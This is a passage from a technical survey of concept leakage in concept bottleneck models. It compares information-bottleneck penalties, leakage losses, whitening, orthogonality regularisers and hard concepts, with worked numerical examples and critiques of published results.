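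If CTL is low and accuracy does not fall, a concept may still carry irrelevant information. To check, the builder can choose a few properties that would be harmful for a concept to encode, such as the make of the x-ray machine or the patient's sex, label them for part of the data, and calculate URR. This requires far fewer labels than adding a concept, because only the two small classifiers train on them.

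Neither intervention results nor CTL reliably indicates leakage in vectors, so concept embedding models need a different combination of measures. URR still works because its classifiers can take inputs of any length. On MPI3D, Almudévar and colleagues measured a URR of 43% for a concept embedding model, compared with 28% for a standard CBM and 35% for the network trained without concepts.

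## Penalising information that does not belong to the concept

Raising the concept weight reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it, partly because the concept loss barely changes when a score moves from −9 to −8. A regulariser can penalise the hidden information directly. Most such penalties derive from the information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 2000. Its aim is to learn a representation z that keeps the information in an input x about a target y and discards the rest. Training minimises I(x; z) − βI(z; y), where β sets the weight given to keeping information about the target relative to compressing the input.

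### Minimal CBMs

Almudévar and colleagues apply this idea to each concept separately. They add a penalty to the usual losses on I(z; x | c), the hidden information, which is zero for a clean concept. They call the result a minimal CBM.

A training program can't compute I(z; x | c) directly, so the derivation replaces it with something simpler. It treats the score as noisy: the encoder outputs a value g(x), and z is that value plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². Let p(z | x) be the distribution of the score for one input, and p(z | c) its distribution over all inputs with the same concept label. If these two distributions are the same for every input, the score reveals nothing beyond the label. The hidden information is their average difference:

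I(z; x | c) = E[KL(p(z | x) ‖ p(z | c))]

E is the average over the data, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical.

The distribution p(z | c) is still unknown, because it depends on every input with that label. But putting any fixed distribution q(z | c) in its place can only increase the average:

I(z; x | c) ≤ E[KL(p(z | x) ‖ q(z | c))]

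Training can therefore minimise the right-hand side, and the hidden information can't exceed it. Almudévar and colleagues choose a Gaussian for q with the same variance σ², centred on a fixed target t(c), which is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. For two Gaussians with equal variance, the divergence depends only on the distance between their centres:

KL = (g(x) − t(c))² / (2σ²)

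The penalty is a squared distance to a target. In the running example with σ = 1, the leaky value is −1 and its target is −3, so its penalty is 2²/2 = 2. The penalty is zero for the other three rows, so the average over the four rows is 0.5. Training adds this average, multiplied by a weight γ, to the task loss and the concept loss.

Unlike the concept loss, the penalty also applies to extreme scores. Scores of −9 and −8 for an absent concept receive penalties of 18 and 12.5, so both move back towards −3 and the difference between them disappears. An encoder that output −9 for every input without c1 would also receive a penalty of 18, although those scores would contain no extra information. This is a drawback of using a fixed target, but it does little harm because the encoder can move all those scores to −3.

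Without the noise, a class predictor with large weights could separate −3 from −2.5, and the difference would add only 0.03 on average to the encoder's penalty. With noise of standard deviation 1, the distributions around the two values overlap so much that the difference is nearly useless to the predictor.

### What the penalty removed

To test the method, Almudévar and colleagues measured the uncertainty reduction ratio (URR) for unlabelled properties.

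| Dataset | Standard CBM | Minimal CBM |
|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% |

The method removed all the measurable hidden information from the synthetic robot-arm images, about a third of the small amount in CUB, and almost none in CIFAR-10. Concept accuracy stayed nearly the same.

Uncertainty about the concepts may explain the difference. Suppose an encoder can tell from a blurry image only that c1 has a 70% probability of being present. The output with the lowest expected penalty is then the average of the two targets weighted by probability, 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.2. For an image with a probability of 60%, it is 0.6. The score still varies with how much each image resembles the concept, so it can leak information as the scores in Mahinpei and colleagues' digit experiment did. On synthetic images, the encoder can identify nearly every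 factor with certainty, so the scores can settle at the two targets. The photographs in CIFAR-10 are tiny, and their concepts came from a language model, so many are probably hard to determine from the image.

If this is right, a larger γ won't clean up such concepts completely. Better labels or a better encoder would help more.

### A defined value for interventions

The targets also address a problem with interventions on logits. A concept cannot be set to "present" by inverting the sigmoid, because no finite score corresponds to a probability of 1. A probability just below 1 gives a finite score, but the score depends heavily on the probability chosen. A probability of 0.99 corresponds to a score of 4.6 and 0.999 to a score of 6.9, and the class predictor may never have received either value in training.

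Almudévar and colleagues object to the inversion itself. The sigmoid gives p(c | z), the probability of the concept for a known score. An intervention requires the opposite, p(z | c), the scores that go with a known concept. By Bayes' rule,

p(z | c) = p(c | z) p(z) / p(c)

so the answer depends on p(z), how often the encoder produces each score, and the inverse sigmoid ignores this. In the running example, the scores for "c1 absent" are −3 and −1, equally often. Neither value alone represents the absence of c1, since each also states whether c2 is present.

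The common alternative is the percentile rule, which Koh and colleagues called ad hoc when they introduced it. They suspected that it made interventions less effective in their joint and sequential models. *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) still uses the rule because it keeps the inserted values within the range that the class predictor was trained on. However, the percentiles cover all training images, so they depend on how common the concept is. If a concept is present in only 2% of images, the 95th percentile is the score of an image without it. For the rarest concepts in CUB, present in about 5% of species, the 95th percentile falls near the boundary between images with the concept and images without it.

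In a minimal CBM, the intervention values are the encoder's training targets. The encoder has learned to output about −3 for every input without c1, and the class predictor has learned to use that value. If a user confirms that c1 is absent, the score hardly changes and the predicted class stays the same, whereas with the leaky encoder the class could change.

This works only to the extent that the penalty has removed unrelated information from the score. Where a score still encodes other properties, as on CIFAR-10, setting it to −3 also erases them. A clean score also doesn't make up for a missing concept, so the 75% ceiling in the running example applies with or without corrections.

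### Penalising all information about the input

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalise I(x; ĉ), everything that the predicted concepts ĉ reveal about the input. Their objective is to maximise

I(h; ĉ) + I(ĉ; y) − βI(x; ĉ)

where h stands for the network's activations before the concept layer. In practice, the first term becomes the usual concept loss and the second the usual task loss.

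This penalty covers more than the one in a minimal CBM. Because the encoder sees only the input, the total splits into two parts:

I(x; ĉ) = I(c; ĉ) + I(x; ĉ | c)

The first part is information about the true concepts, which the model should keep, and only the second is hidden information. In the running example, the leaky score carries 1.5 bits about the input: 1 bit about c1 and half a bit about c2. A clean score carries only the 1 bit about c1 but still incurs a penalty, so the concept loss has to prevent training from removing that bit too.

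The objective also rewards some leakage. The leaked half bit in the example is information about the answer, so it adds 0.5 to the second term and incurs a penalty of 0.5β. At β = 0.5, the value that Galliamov and colleagues use, leaking it gives the encoder a net gain of 0.25 bits. For any β below 1, the penalty discourages irrelevant information, but leaking information about the answer still yields a net gain, and only the concept loss opposes this leakage.

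To make the concept scores noisy, they attach two small output layers to the network. One gives the mean of each score and the other its standard deviation, and the model passes on a random sample. They then use one of two losses:

- **The bound-based version** rearranges the objective into the task loss plus (1 − β) times the difference between the concept loss and the entropy of the scores. For Gaussian scores, the entropy is the sum of the logarithms of the standard deviations, up to a constant, so this loss rewards noisier scores. It no longer contains an explicit estimate of I(x; ĉ), and raising β also lowers the weight of the concept loss.
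- **The estimator-based version** keeps the ordinary losses and adds βI(x; ĉ). For each sampled score, it compares how likely that score is for its own input with how likely it is across a random batch of 64 other inputs. The average difference between the logarithms of these likelihoods estimates the information.

The bound-based version trained poorly when the entropy term could change the main image network. Once it no longer could, the two versions performed about equally well.

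Galliamov and colleagues evaluated leakage with the oracle impurity score (OIS) and the niche impurity score (NIS). For a soft, jointly trained CBM on CUB, the OIS values, multiplied by 100, were:

| Concepts used in training | Plain | Bound-based | Estimator-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 4.69 | 2.01 | 2.00 |
| random half | 12.97 | 10.95 | 11.03 |
| without the half most informative about the answer | 16.29 | 13.26 | 13.23 |

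In the first row, the typical difference between the AUROCs of predicted and true concepts, which is half the OIS, fell from 2.3 points to 1.0. When the most informative concepts were missing, the penalty reduced the OIS by only 19%, compared with 57% for the full set. This is expected given the objective, because leaked information about the answer is more useful when concepts are missing.

### Does compression explain the lower scores?

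Galliamov and colleagues attribute the improvement to compression, but when they estimated I(x; ĉ) for the soft joint model, they found that the plain CBM had compressed the input more than the penalised versions. They argue that plain CBMs "over-compress" and lose useful features, while the penalised models keep the information relevant to the answer and drop the rest.

The split above shows that the total could rise while the hidden part falls, if information about the concepts increases by more than the hidden part decreases. But they did not measure the hidden part separately, and concept accuracy on CUB rose by at most half a point, from 95.6% to 96.1%, so it is unclear where so much extra concept information would come from. The account fits better for an intervention-aware variant of the concept embedding model, where the penalty did reduce I(x; ĉ). For a third design, which predicts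 concepts one after another, the measurements were too noisy to tell.

Noise is another possible explanation, because the penalised models pass on randomly sampled scores while the plain CBM passes on exact ones. The sampling alone would blur small differences between scores. A model with the same noise and β = 0 would separate the effect of the noise from that of the penalty.

The impurity scores add further doubt. On CUB, an independently trained hard CBM had an OIS of 3.77, while the penalised soft model scored 2.01. The hard model has almost no capacity to leak, so it is hard to believe that the soft model leaks less. Parisini and colleagues found that OIS doesn't reliably identify clean models. Part of the fall in OIS may reflect the model's concept scores ranking images better on related concepts.

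Some of the published results also need checking. For two of the unpenalised models, every score and standard deviation is identical on CUB and AwA2, so one of the tables must contain an error. The scores on a third dataset, aPY (everyday objects from 32 classes), are all within 0.15 of those on AwA2, although the images and concepts are different. The three datasets therefore provide less independent support than they appear to.

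The intervention results have a similar problem. Galliamov and colleagues corrected randomly chosen groups of related concepts and report that the accuracy of penalised models rises with each group, while the plain soft model dips partway through. Averaged over all the corrections, accuracy on CUB was 65.6% for the bound-based version and 54.4% for the plain CBM. But the bound-based model starts at 72.7% before any correction, and if its accuracy only rose from there, the average couldn't be lower than 72.7%. Either the models in this test were less accurate to begin with, or the corrections often made them worse.

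They also prove that the penalty tightens a theoretical limit on the error for new data if β is small enough. For the 4,796 training images in CUB, β must be below about 0.002, so the theorem doesn't cover the experiments, which use a β of 0.5.

### Penalising excess information about the answer

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn a measure of leakage into a training loss. Their model classifies inputs that combine an image and a text, such as a news photograph and the abstract of the article. CLIP encodes both, and a concept layer computes scores from the combined result. The loss squares the difference on which the concepts-task leakage score (CTL) is based:

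L_leak = [(I(ĉi; y) − I(ci; y)) / H(y)]²

For the leaky score in the running example, the expression in brackets is 0.62, so the loss is 0.38.

Training needs a version of this formula that changes smoothly with the scores. Moreau and colleagues therefore place a small Gaussian curve on every score in the batch and add up the curves to estimate how densely the scores lie at each point. Sorting the scores into bins would not work, because a small change usually leaves a score in the same bin and gives no gradient. The method makes one density estimate for all examples and one for each class. A score that is much more typical of its own class than of the whole batch reveals information about the class.

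The width of the curves limits what the loss can detect. In the running example, the rule for setting the width would give about 1 for a batch of 128. Scores of −3 and −1 are two widths apart, so the loss detects most of the difference. Scores of −3 and −2.5 are less than half a width apart, so the loss barely distinguishes them. The model adds no noise to the scores, so a class predictor with large weights could still use that difference.

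Each batch also needs several examples of every class. With all 200 CUB species, a batch of 128 would contain fewer than one image per species on average. To reduce computation, Moreau and colleagues used only 15 of the species, with text descriptions generated from the birds' attributes.

Unlike CTL itself, the squared loss also penalises negative differences, which is meant to preserve the information in the true concepts. However, any information about the class can offset a negative difference, so an encoder that detects a concept poorly can lower the loss by encoding some other clue to the class.

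The full model also replaces the linear class predictor with a Kolmogorov–Arnold layer, which learns a separate curve for each concept and class and adds up the results. With the smaller of two CLIP versions, average CTL was as follows:

| Dataset | Independent CBM | Label-free CBM | Model with leakage loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (text) | 0.028 | 0.212 | 0.005 |
| DBpedia (text) | 0.027 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
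| N24News (image and text) | 0.027 | 0.388 | 0.005 |
| CUB, 15 species (image and text) | 0.032 | 0.063 | 0.026 |

The reduction in leakage is large on the news and encyclopedia data, and the leakage loss accounts for much of it on N24News. Interconcept leakage also fell, although the loss doesn't target it. On CUB, the advantage over independent training is small, and with the larger CLIP the independent model leaks less, scoring 0.025 against 0.045 for the model with the leakage loss. Moreau and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they write that their model beats all others on leakage by a large margin on every dataset.

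Early in training on N24News, for example, the scores for the concept "athletic performance" were highest for sports articles, as they should be, but they also differed between articles on food, music and technology. Later in training, the scores for those three classes became nearly the same.

A low CTL is weak evidence of low leakage if the model was trained to minimise CTL. The loss can miss information spread over several concepts, because each of its terms covers only one concept. CTL also doesn't measure whether the model uses its concepts at all. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.0017 for an energy-based concept model and 0.0523 for a standard CBM. The energy-based model has the lower CTL because it predicts the answer from the image instead of the concepts. *CBM-Bench* uses CTL to measure leakage, so a model trained with this loss would have an advantage on that benchmark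 too.

Interventions provide a more independent check. On N24News, only the model with the leakage loss kept improving as true concept values replaced predicted ones. The independent model improved at first and then declined slightly, and the label-free model barely changed. But the "true" values are also similarity scores, computed by a larger CLIP and a text encoder. If the score for "athletic performance" already distinguishes food from music, the loss treats that difference as part of the concept.

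### Choosing a penalty

The three penalties give different results for the two encoders in the running example:

| | Minimal CBM | Concepts' information bottleneck | Leakage loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it targets | information beyond the true concept | all information about the input | excess information about the answer |
| Leaky encoder | 0.5 bits | 1.5 bits | 0.38 |
| Clean encoder | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
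| Discourages irrelevant information | yes | yes | no |
| What it needs besides concept labels | a target for each concept value | noisy scores and an estimator | several examples of each class per batch |

The penalty of Almudévar and colleagues is the best default for yes-or-no concepts. It directly targets the definition of a clean concept, takes one line of code, and gives interventions a defined value. It also has the most convincing evidence, since URR measures hidden properties that are not included in the training loss. The leakage loss suits tasks with few classes and concepts with graded labels, which have no obvious pair of targets. The case for penalising I(x; ĉ) is weaker, because that penalty also penalises wanted information and the experiments don't show that compression caused the improvement.

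None of these penalties suits a builder who wants to keep leaked information to make up for missing concepts, as Espinosa Zarlenga recommends in some cases. Such a builder could instead penalise the harm leakage does to interventions. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, add a loss that grows whenever correcting one more concept makes the answer worse. This makes corrections safer but leaves the leaked information in place.

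### Setting the strength without labels for hidden properties

URR would be the natural guide to choosing the penalty strength γ, but it needs labels for the hidden properties, which a builder usually lacks. For a minimal CBM, there is a mathematical reason to start at γ = 1. Hidden information can't lower the task loss by more than the amount of that information, and the penalty is at least as large as that amount. At γ = 1, leakage therefore adds at least as much to the total loss through the penalty as it removes from the task loss.

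This calculation assumes that the scores contain the noise, that the task loss is −ln of the probability given to the correct answer, and that the penalty is summed over concepts. If the code averages over 112 concepts, the equivalent weight is 112. The published algorithm also omits the factor ½, which halves the required weight.

The builder can then withhold a few labelled concepts, train the model without them, and treat them as the hidden properties when calculating URR. If URR for the withheld concepts stops falling as γ rises, a stronger penalty is unlikely to help. The withheld concepts should resemble the properties the builder worries about, since a model that no longer encodes wing colour may still encode the background.

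OIS needs only the concept labels and can help rule out a γ that is far too low, but it is too noisy for choosing between neighbouring values.

The average penalty on held-out data is also an upper limit on the hidden information, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). An average of 0.01 means that a concept hides at most 0.014 bits. But the limit is useful only if concept predictions are almost perfect. A score at the wrong target has a penalty of 6²/2 = 18, so an error rate of 3% adds 0.54 to the average, even if the encoder hides nothing else.

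There is less guidance for the other two methods. Galliamov and colleagues tried six values of β from 0.1 to 0.9, found no clear pattern in accuracy, and settled on 0.5. They did not report leakage for each value, so the comparison doesn't show whether a stronger penalty produces cleaner concepts.

Moreau and colleagues avoid most of the tuning by rescaling the leakage loss. They divide it by its own running average and multiply it by the running average of the task loss, so that the two losses are about the same size. A further factor rises gradually from 0 to 1 during training so that the encoder can learn the concepts first. Rescaling also keeps the penalty strong as leakage declines, when the squared loss alone would have almost no gradient. The disadvantage is that the penalty stays strong even when real leakage is close to zero. The magnified loss is then largely estimation error, so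 the builder should monitor concept accuracy late in training and stop if it begins to fall.

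## Separating concepts by decorrelation and orthogonality

Information penalties need a way to estimate or limit the information each concept value carries. Other regularisers act on the geometry of the representations and need only averages and dot products. Some of these decorrelate the concept values, so that one value doesn't tend to rise or fall with another across inputs. Others make the concept vectors orthogonal, or at right angles to each other. Decorrelation and orthogonality have different effects when the concepts themselves are related.

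### Concept whitening

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, proposed a layer that replaces batch normalisation, a standard step that shifts and rescales each activation in a network to mean 0 and variance 1. Their layer also decorrelates the activations and assigns some of them to named concepts. As in a post-hoc CBM, the concept examples can come from another dataset. The layer processes the activations z in three steps:

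1. **Centre.** Subtract the average activations μ. If all the data lie far from the origin, the examples of every concept lie in nearly the same direction from it.
2. **Whiten.** Multiply by a matrix W that makes the activations uncorrelated, each with variance 1. If the covariance matrix has its eigenvectors in the columns of D and its eigenvalues on the diagonal of Λ, then W = DΛ^(−1/2)Dᵀ. Statisticians call this symmetric choice ZCA whitening.
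3. **Rotate.** Multiply by Qᵀ, where Q is an orthogonal matrix chosen so that axis j responds most to examples of concept j.

The output is QᵀW(z − μ). The rotation preserves the whitening because the covariance matrix after step 2 is the identity I, and QᵀIQ = I for every orthogonal Q.

To find Q, training maximises the average activation of each concept's examples on that concept's axis. An ordinary gradient step would stretch the axes or change the angles between them, so Chen and colleagues update Q with the Cayley transform:

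Q_new = (I + (η/2)A)⁻¹ (I − (η/2)A) Q, where A = GQᵀ − QGᵀ

Here G is the gradient and η is the step size. Transposing A reverses its sign, which makes the factor in front of Q orthogonal, so Q stays orthogonal after each update. In two dimensions, this factor is a rotation by a small angle. The network learns its task with Q fixed, and every 20 batches Q is updated while everything else is fixed.

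Chen and colleagues put the whitening layer into four pretrained networks that classify photographs into 365 kinds of scene. After one more pass through the training data, accuracy had changed by −0.6 to +0.2 points. In a ResNet18, the layer reduced the average cosine similarity between images of different concepts from about 0.74 to 0.05. Training the network to classify the concepts without whitening left the similarity at about 0.74, so concept labels alone did not produce orthogonal representations.

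They measure an axis's purity by the AUROC with which it ranks images of its own concept above images of 79 other kinds of object. Near the end of the network, the AUROC was 0.99 for "airplane", 0.97 for "person" and 0.91 for "bed". Across 14 concepts, it was generally higher than for concept activation vectors. But a high AUROC doesn't rule out hidden information about other concepts.

### What whitening does to related concepts

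Suppose an encoder outputs +1 when a property is present and −1 when it is absent, and is always correct for "black wings" and "black tail". Half of the birds have black wings, half have a black tail, and the two labels agree for 90% of birds. Each output then has variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

The covariance matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 off it. Its eigenvalues are 1.8, for the direction in which both values rise together, and 0.2, for the direction in which one rises as the other falls. Whitening scales the data by 1/√1.8 = 0.745 along the first direction and by 1/√0.2 = 2.236 along the second. The whitening matrix W therefore has (0.745 + 2.236)/2 = 1.49 on the diagonal and (0.745 − 2.236)/2 = −0.75 off it. The whitened wing value is 1.49 times the old wing value minus 0.75 times the old tail value.

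| Black wings | Black tail | Share of birds | Values before | Values after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 45% | (1, 1) | (0.75, 0.75) |
| yes | no | 5% | (1, −1) | (2.24, −2.24) |
| no | yes | 5% | (−1, 1) | (−2.24, 2.24) |
| no | no | 45% | (−1, −1) | (−0.75, −0.75) |

The whitened values are uncorrelated, but the encoder is no longer clean. A wing value of 0.75 means that the tail is black, and 2.24 means that it isn't. The true wing label carries 0.53 bits of information about the tail, while the whitened wing value carries the full 1 bit, so whitening has created 0.47 bits of interconcept leakage. The rotation can't repair this because the two axes are already aligned with their concepts as well as possible. The AUROC is 1 because every bird with black wings still has a higher wing value than every bird without them.

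The value's meaning has also changed. The birds that score highest for "black wings" are now the ones whose tails are not black.

The main objection to decorrelation is that real concepts are often correlated. If each value depends only on its own concept and is higher when that concept is present, then correlated concepts always give correlated values. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) shows that the CUB concepts most informative about the species are highly correlated. Some concepts are also logically related. Espinosa Zarlenga notes, for example, that "black" entails "dark colour". Chen and colleagues conceded the objection, with "airplane" and "sky" as their example, and suggested sorting the concepts into unrelated topics and decorrelating only between topics.

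### Orthogonal directions

Making the concept directions orthogonal need not cause this distortion. In the example, the wing and tail axes are already at right angles before whitening, even though the wing and tail values have a correlation of 0.8.

*Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) shows that orthogonal weights do not guarantee orthogonal activations. The paper trains a detector of AI-generated images with eight learned dimensions. A penalty on the weights made them exactly orthogonal, but the activations still deviated from orthogonality by 2.64 on the paper's measure. A penalty on the activations themselves reduced this to 0.43. The paper favours the second penalty when people will analyse the activations, but for named concepts this is only safe if the concepts are unrelated.

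Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, apply a penalty to concept activation vectors. They train all the vectors together and minimise

L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

where L_CAV is the usual loss for finding the directions. Each row of C is one concept's vector, scaled to length 1, so CCᵀ contains the cosine similarity of every pair.

The orthogonality penalty helps in the earlier example with two activations because the unwanted overlap came from the choice of examples and not from the network's activations. c1 and c2 occurred together too often in the chosen examples, so the direction for c1 came out as (1, 0.5) instead of (1, 0). By symmetry, the direction for c2 is (0.5, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.8, which gives a penalty of 2 × 0.8² = 1.28. The nearest orthogonal pair is (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are the clean directions.

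On the 40 face attributes in CelebA, Erogullari and colleagues made the directions almost perfectly orthogonal with little loss in average AUROC. Values of α from 0.0001 to 1 worked best, and much larger ones caused a sharp drop. The effect varied by attribute, with "pale skin" becoming easier to detect and "young" becoming harder.

They also tested whether the new directions are better for editing. In an image generator, adding the original "necktie" direction to a face also added a moustache and glasses, while the orthogonal direction added only the necktie. In another test, they stamped a date on 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a classifier learned to use the date as a shortcut. A white box often appeared with the date. Removing the original date direction from the activations clearly lowered accuracy on clean photographs, because it removed related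 information too. When they removed the orthogonal direction instead, accuracy was good on both clean photographs and photographs that all carried the date.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for orthogonal directions. It assumes that changing one concept must not affect a linear classifier's prediction of another. A model needs something like this to recognise black wings on a bird with an unfamiliar tail. A change in the tail must then move the activations at right angles to the wing classifier's weights. The argument doesn't require wings and tails to be unrelated in the data, because it concerns what happens when one concept changes.

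Orthogonality is less clearly useful when a method discovers concepts without labels. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) compares 448 directions in a ResNet18 with and without an orthogonality constraint. Dropping the constraint raised precision from 0.71 to 0.88 and roughly halved redundancy, but lowered recall from 0.30 to 0.18.

A builder can reserve a dimension for a single concept. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) does this for "red" in a small network that compresses and reconstructs colours. When red examples were only pulled towards the dimension, colours opposite to red used it too, so a second penalty pushed other colours away. With both in place, the damage from deleting the dimension depended closely on a colour's similarity to red (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit).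 But colours are a very simple domain, and the test doesn't involve predicting an answer from concepts.

### The concept orthogonal loss

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, add a contrastive loss, which compares pairs of inputs, to CBM training. It acts on q, the layer of activations from which the encoder computes all the concepts:

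L_COL = (1 − d₁) + λ|d₂|

For each concept, d₁ combines the cosine similarities between the q vectors of inputs with the same label, and d₂ combines those between inputs with different labels. The loss pushes d₁ towards 1 and d₂ towards 0. The paper writes both as sums, but a target of 1 makes sense only for an average. Here λ balances the two terms and is not the concept weight.

The loss improved concept accuracy on CUB, mostly in models that had started lower:

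| Model | Without the loss | With the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 96.6% | 97.2% |
| Joint CBM | 93.2% | 96.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 94.8% | 97.0% |
| Coop-CBM | 93.9% | 97.3% |

In Coop-CBM, Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou's own model, the encoder also learns to predict the answer directly from q. Adding the orthogonality loss raised Coop-CBM's task accuracy from 83.6% to 84.1% on CUB and from 96.6% to 97.0% on AwA2.

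Despite its name, the loss doesn't make the representations of different concepts orthogonal to each other. All concepts share the same q, and the loss compares the q vectors of different inputs. If two birds have the same wings but different tails, the loss pulls their vectors together for the wing concept and pushes them apart for the tail concept, so how similar the vectors become depends largely on how many labels the birds share. With CUB's voted labels, the loss therefore rewards grouping images by species, which could explain the higher concept accuracy.

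To check for leakage, Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou rounded the predicted concepts to 0 or 1 at test time. Coop-CBM's accuracy on CUB fell by 0.6 points without the loss and by 0.1 with it. Both drops are small, which suggests that the class predictor made little use of the exact concept values. However, the difference between the drops is within the variation across runs. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou leave better leakage metrics and the choice of which concepts to make orthogonal to future work.

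*Discovering Fine-Grained Visual-Concept Relations by Disentangled Optimal Transport Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) trains another CBM with two orthogonality losses. Most of its class-predictor weights ended up small, even without a sparsity penalty. As with VLG-CBM, the small weights make explanations shorter but don't clean the concept values.

### Why uncorrelated values can still leak the answer

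Correlation measures only whether two values tend to rise or fall together on average. In the running example, suppose that c1 and c2 both have labels and that the encoder's score for c1 is −3 with neither concept, −1 with c2 only, +4 with c1 only and +2 with both. The average score is 0.5 whether c2 is present or absent, so the score is uncorrelated with c2. Its sign also correctly indicates whether c1 is present in every case. But each of the four combinations has a different score, so the score completely reveals c2 and the answer.

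If only c1 has labels, a decorrelation penalty can do even less. Without values of c2 to compare with the score, it doesn't penalize the half bit of information about c2 in the original example.

Concept values can also leak information through differences too small to affect a correlation. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built two sets of values for five concepts, using values between 0.95 and 1 for "present" and between 0 and 0.05 for "absent". The exact position within the range was random in the first set, but encoded the labels of the other four concepts in the second. The mutual information gap, a standard measure of disentanglement, was 99.9% for both sets, while the oracle impurity score was 4.7% for the first and 22.6% for the second.

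In image networks, concept whitening can also leave information about other concepts in each axis, because an axis is a whole map of activations, with one number per image region, and the alignment step uses only a summary of that map. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits from 1 to 6, with the task of telling whether the digit is below 4. They aligned two axes with "is a 1" and "is a 2" and gave no examples of "is a 3". In many runs only one axis detected its concept well, so they examined a run in which both had an AUROC above 0.9. From the full map of any single axis, a small network could still predict any of the three concepts with over 95% accuracy. The final layer's weights were also misleading, at 0.874 for the first concept and 0.056 for the second, although the two matter equally for the task.

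Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues likewise found concept whitening at least as impure, by the oracle impurity score, as methods that use no concept labels.

Mahinpei and colleagues recommend minimising the mutual information between concept dimensions if the concepts are independent. They add that even this doesn't guarantee clean concepts. For example, if a and b are independent normal variables with the same variance, then a + b and a − b are also independent of each other, even though each one mixes a and b.

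### Penalising only the excess

The usual reply to the objection that real concepts are often correlated is to compare the learned concepts with the labels, as the oracle impurity score does. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes the problem as learned concepts being more strongly correlated than the true ones. For example, a model might predict "beard" because a person has no hair. In *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024), methods that captured the relations between concepts more robustly also had lower impurity on most datasets, which suggests that a model can keep real relations and still avoid leakage.

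A correlation penalty can follow the same principle:

Σ (corr(zi, zj) − corr(ci, cj))²

In the bird example, this is 0 for the clean values and 0.8² = 0.64 for the whitened ones, so it penalises the distortion that whitening caused. The loss of Erogullari and colleagues allows a rougher version because it weights each pair separately, so a builder can give a low weight to pairs that are truly related.

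The formula still misses the scores −3, −1, +4 and +2, because their correlation with c2 matches that of the true labels. A stricter check calculates the correlation between zi and cj separately for inputs with and without concept i. Both correlations are zero for a clean value, however closely the two concepts are related. The four scores fail this check because their correlation with c2 is +1 when c1 is absent and −1 when it is present. The whitened wing value fails in the same way.

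The minimal CBM penalty enforces this condition indirectly and also covers unlabelled information, which comparisons between concepts cannot do. It therefore remains the better choice for labelled yes-or-no concepts. Orthogonality is most useful for concept directions derived from small sets of examples in which concepts occur together by chance.

A model can also use the relations between concepts. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) replaces separate concept predictions with a joint distribution that includes their dependencies, and *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* also models dependencies. If a bird's tail is out of view and a user confirms that its wings are black, such a model can raise the probability of a black tail from 50% to 90%. A model that treats the concepts as independent would leave the probability unchanged, and the user would have to correct the tail separately.

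## Restricting concepts to discrete values

Penalties discourage a concept value from carrying extra information but don't prevent it. Hard concepts remove most of the capacity for extra information, because the class predictor receives only a 0 or a 1 for each concept. A binary value has an entropy of at most 1 bit, so it can't carry more than 1 bit of information. Encoding a concept that is present half the time uses that whole bit.

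In the running example, the encoder's scores for c1 are −3, −1, +3 and +3. Thresholding them at zero gives 0, 0, 1 and 1, which are the true values of c1. The class predictor can no longer separate −3 from −1, so it has to guess whenever c1 is absent, and task accuracy falls from 100% back to 75%. The information that the concept value carries about the answer falls from 0.81 bits to 0.31 bits, the same as for the true concept. If a user confirms that c1 is absent, the value stays at 0 and the prediction doesn't change.

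### Rounding and averaging

The simplest hard CBM is an independently trained CBM whose concept probabilities are rounded to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5. Rounding gives the class predictor the same kind of input it was trained on, since the true concept labels are also zeros and ones.

Rounding also discards honest doubt. Suppose a blurred image leaves the encoder with a probability of 0.45 for c1. After rounding, the class predictor treats c1 as absent and gives y = 1 a probability of 0.5. The better estimate is 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.73. Havasi and colleagues therefore average the answer over the possible concept settings:

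p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) p(y | c)

With 112 concepts there are 2¹¹² settings, so the model draws random ones instead of adding them all up.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* averages over rounded concepts from several Monte Carlo dropout runs. This raised accuracy on two synthetic datasets designed to make uncertainty about the concepts useful, but made no difference on handwritten digits.

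Unlike rounding, averaging can still leak information, because it weights the prediction for each setting of zeros and ones by a continuous probability, p(c | x). Suppose joint training produces a class predictor that gives y = 1 a probability of 0.4 when c1 is absent and 1 when it is present. The leaky encoder's probabilities for c1 are 0.05 with neither concept, 0.27 with c2 only, and 0.95 whenever c1 is present. The averaged probabilities of y = 1 are then 0.43, 0.56 and 0.97, so the model is right on every input, but only because the probability for c1 also carries information about c2.

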